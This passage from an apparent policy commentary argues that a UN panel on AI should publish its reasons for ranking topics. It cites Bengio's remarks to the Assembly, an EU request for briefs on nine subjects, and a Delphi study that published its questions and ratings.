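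Publishing the reasons for ranking topics wouldn't change a panel's membership, but it would help readers see whether a subject was missing because the evidence was weak, because another body covered it, or because nobody on the panel studied it. Bengio told the Assembly that the UN Panel as a whole had chosen its seven working groups to cover the most pressing themes for policy, but didn't explain how it had judged which were most pressing.

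The panel could easily start by giving reasons for the topics of its shorter briefs. At the June meeting, the EU asked for briefs on nine subjects, including education and labour markets. Ressa replied by listing some of the subjects the panel had discussed, including the environment, child safety, space and quantum technology. There may be good reasons to put space ahead of labour markets, and the panel could state them in a page. The Delphi study published its questions, scales and ratings, so readers can see how its ranking changes with the question. It is unknown whether having to give reasons would change a panel's choice of topics, but it would at least give countries without a member something specific to challenge.
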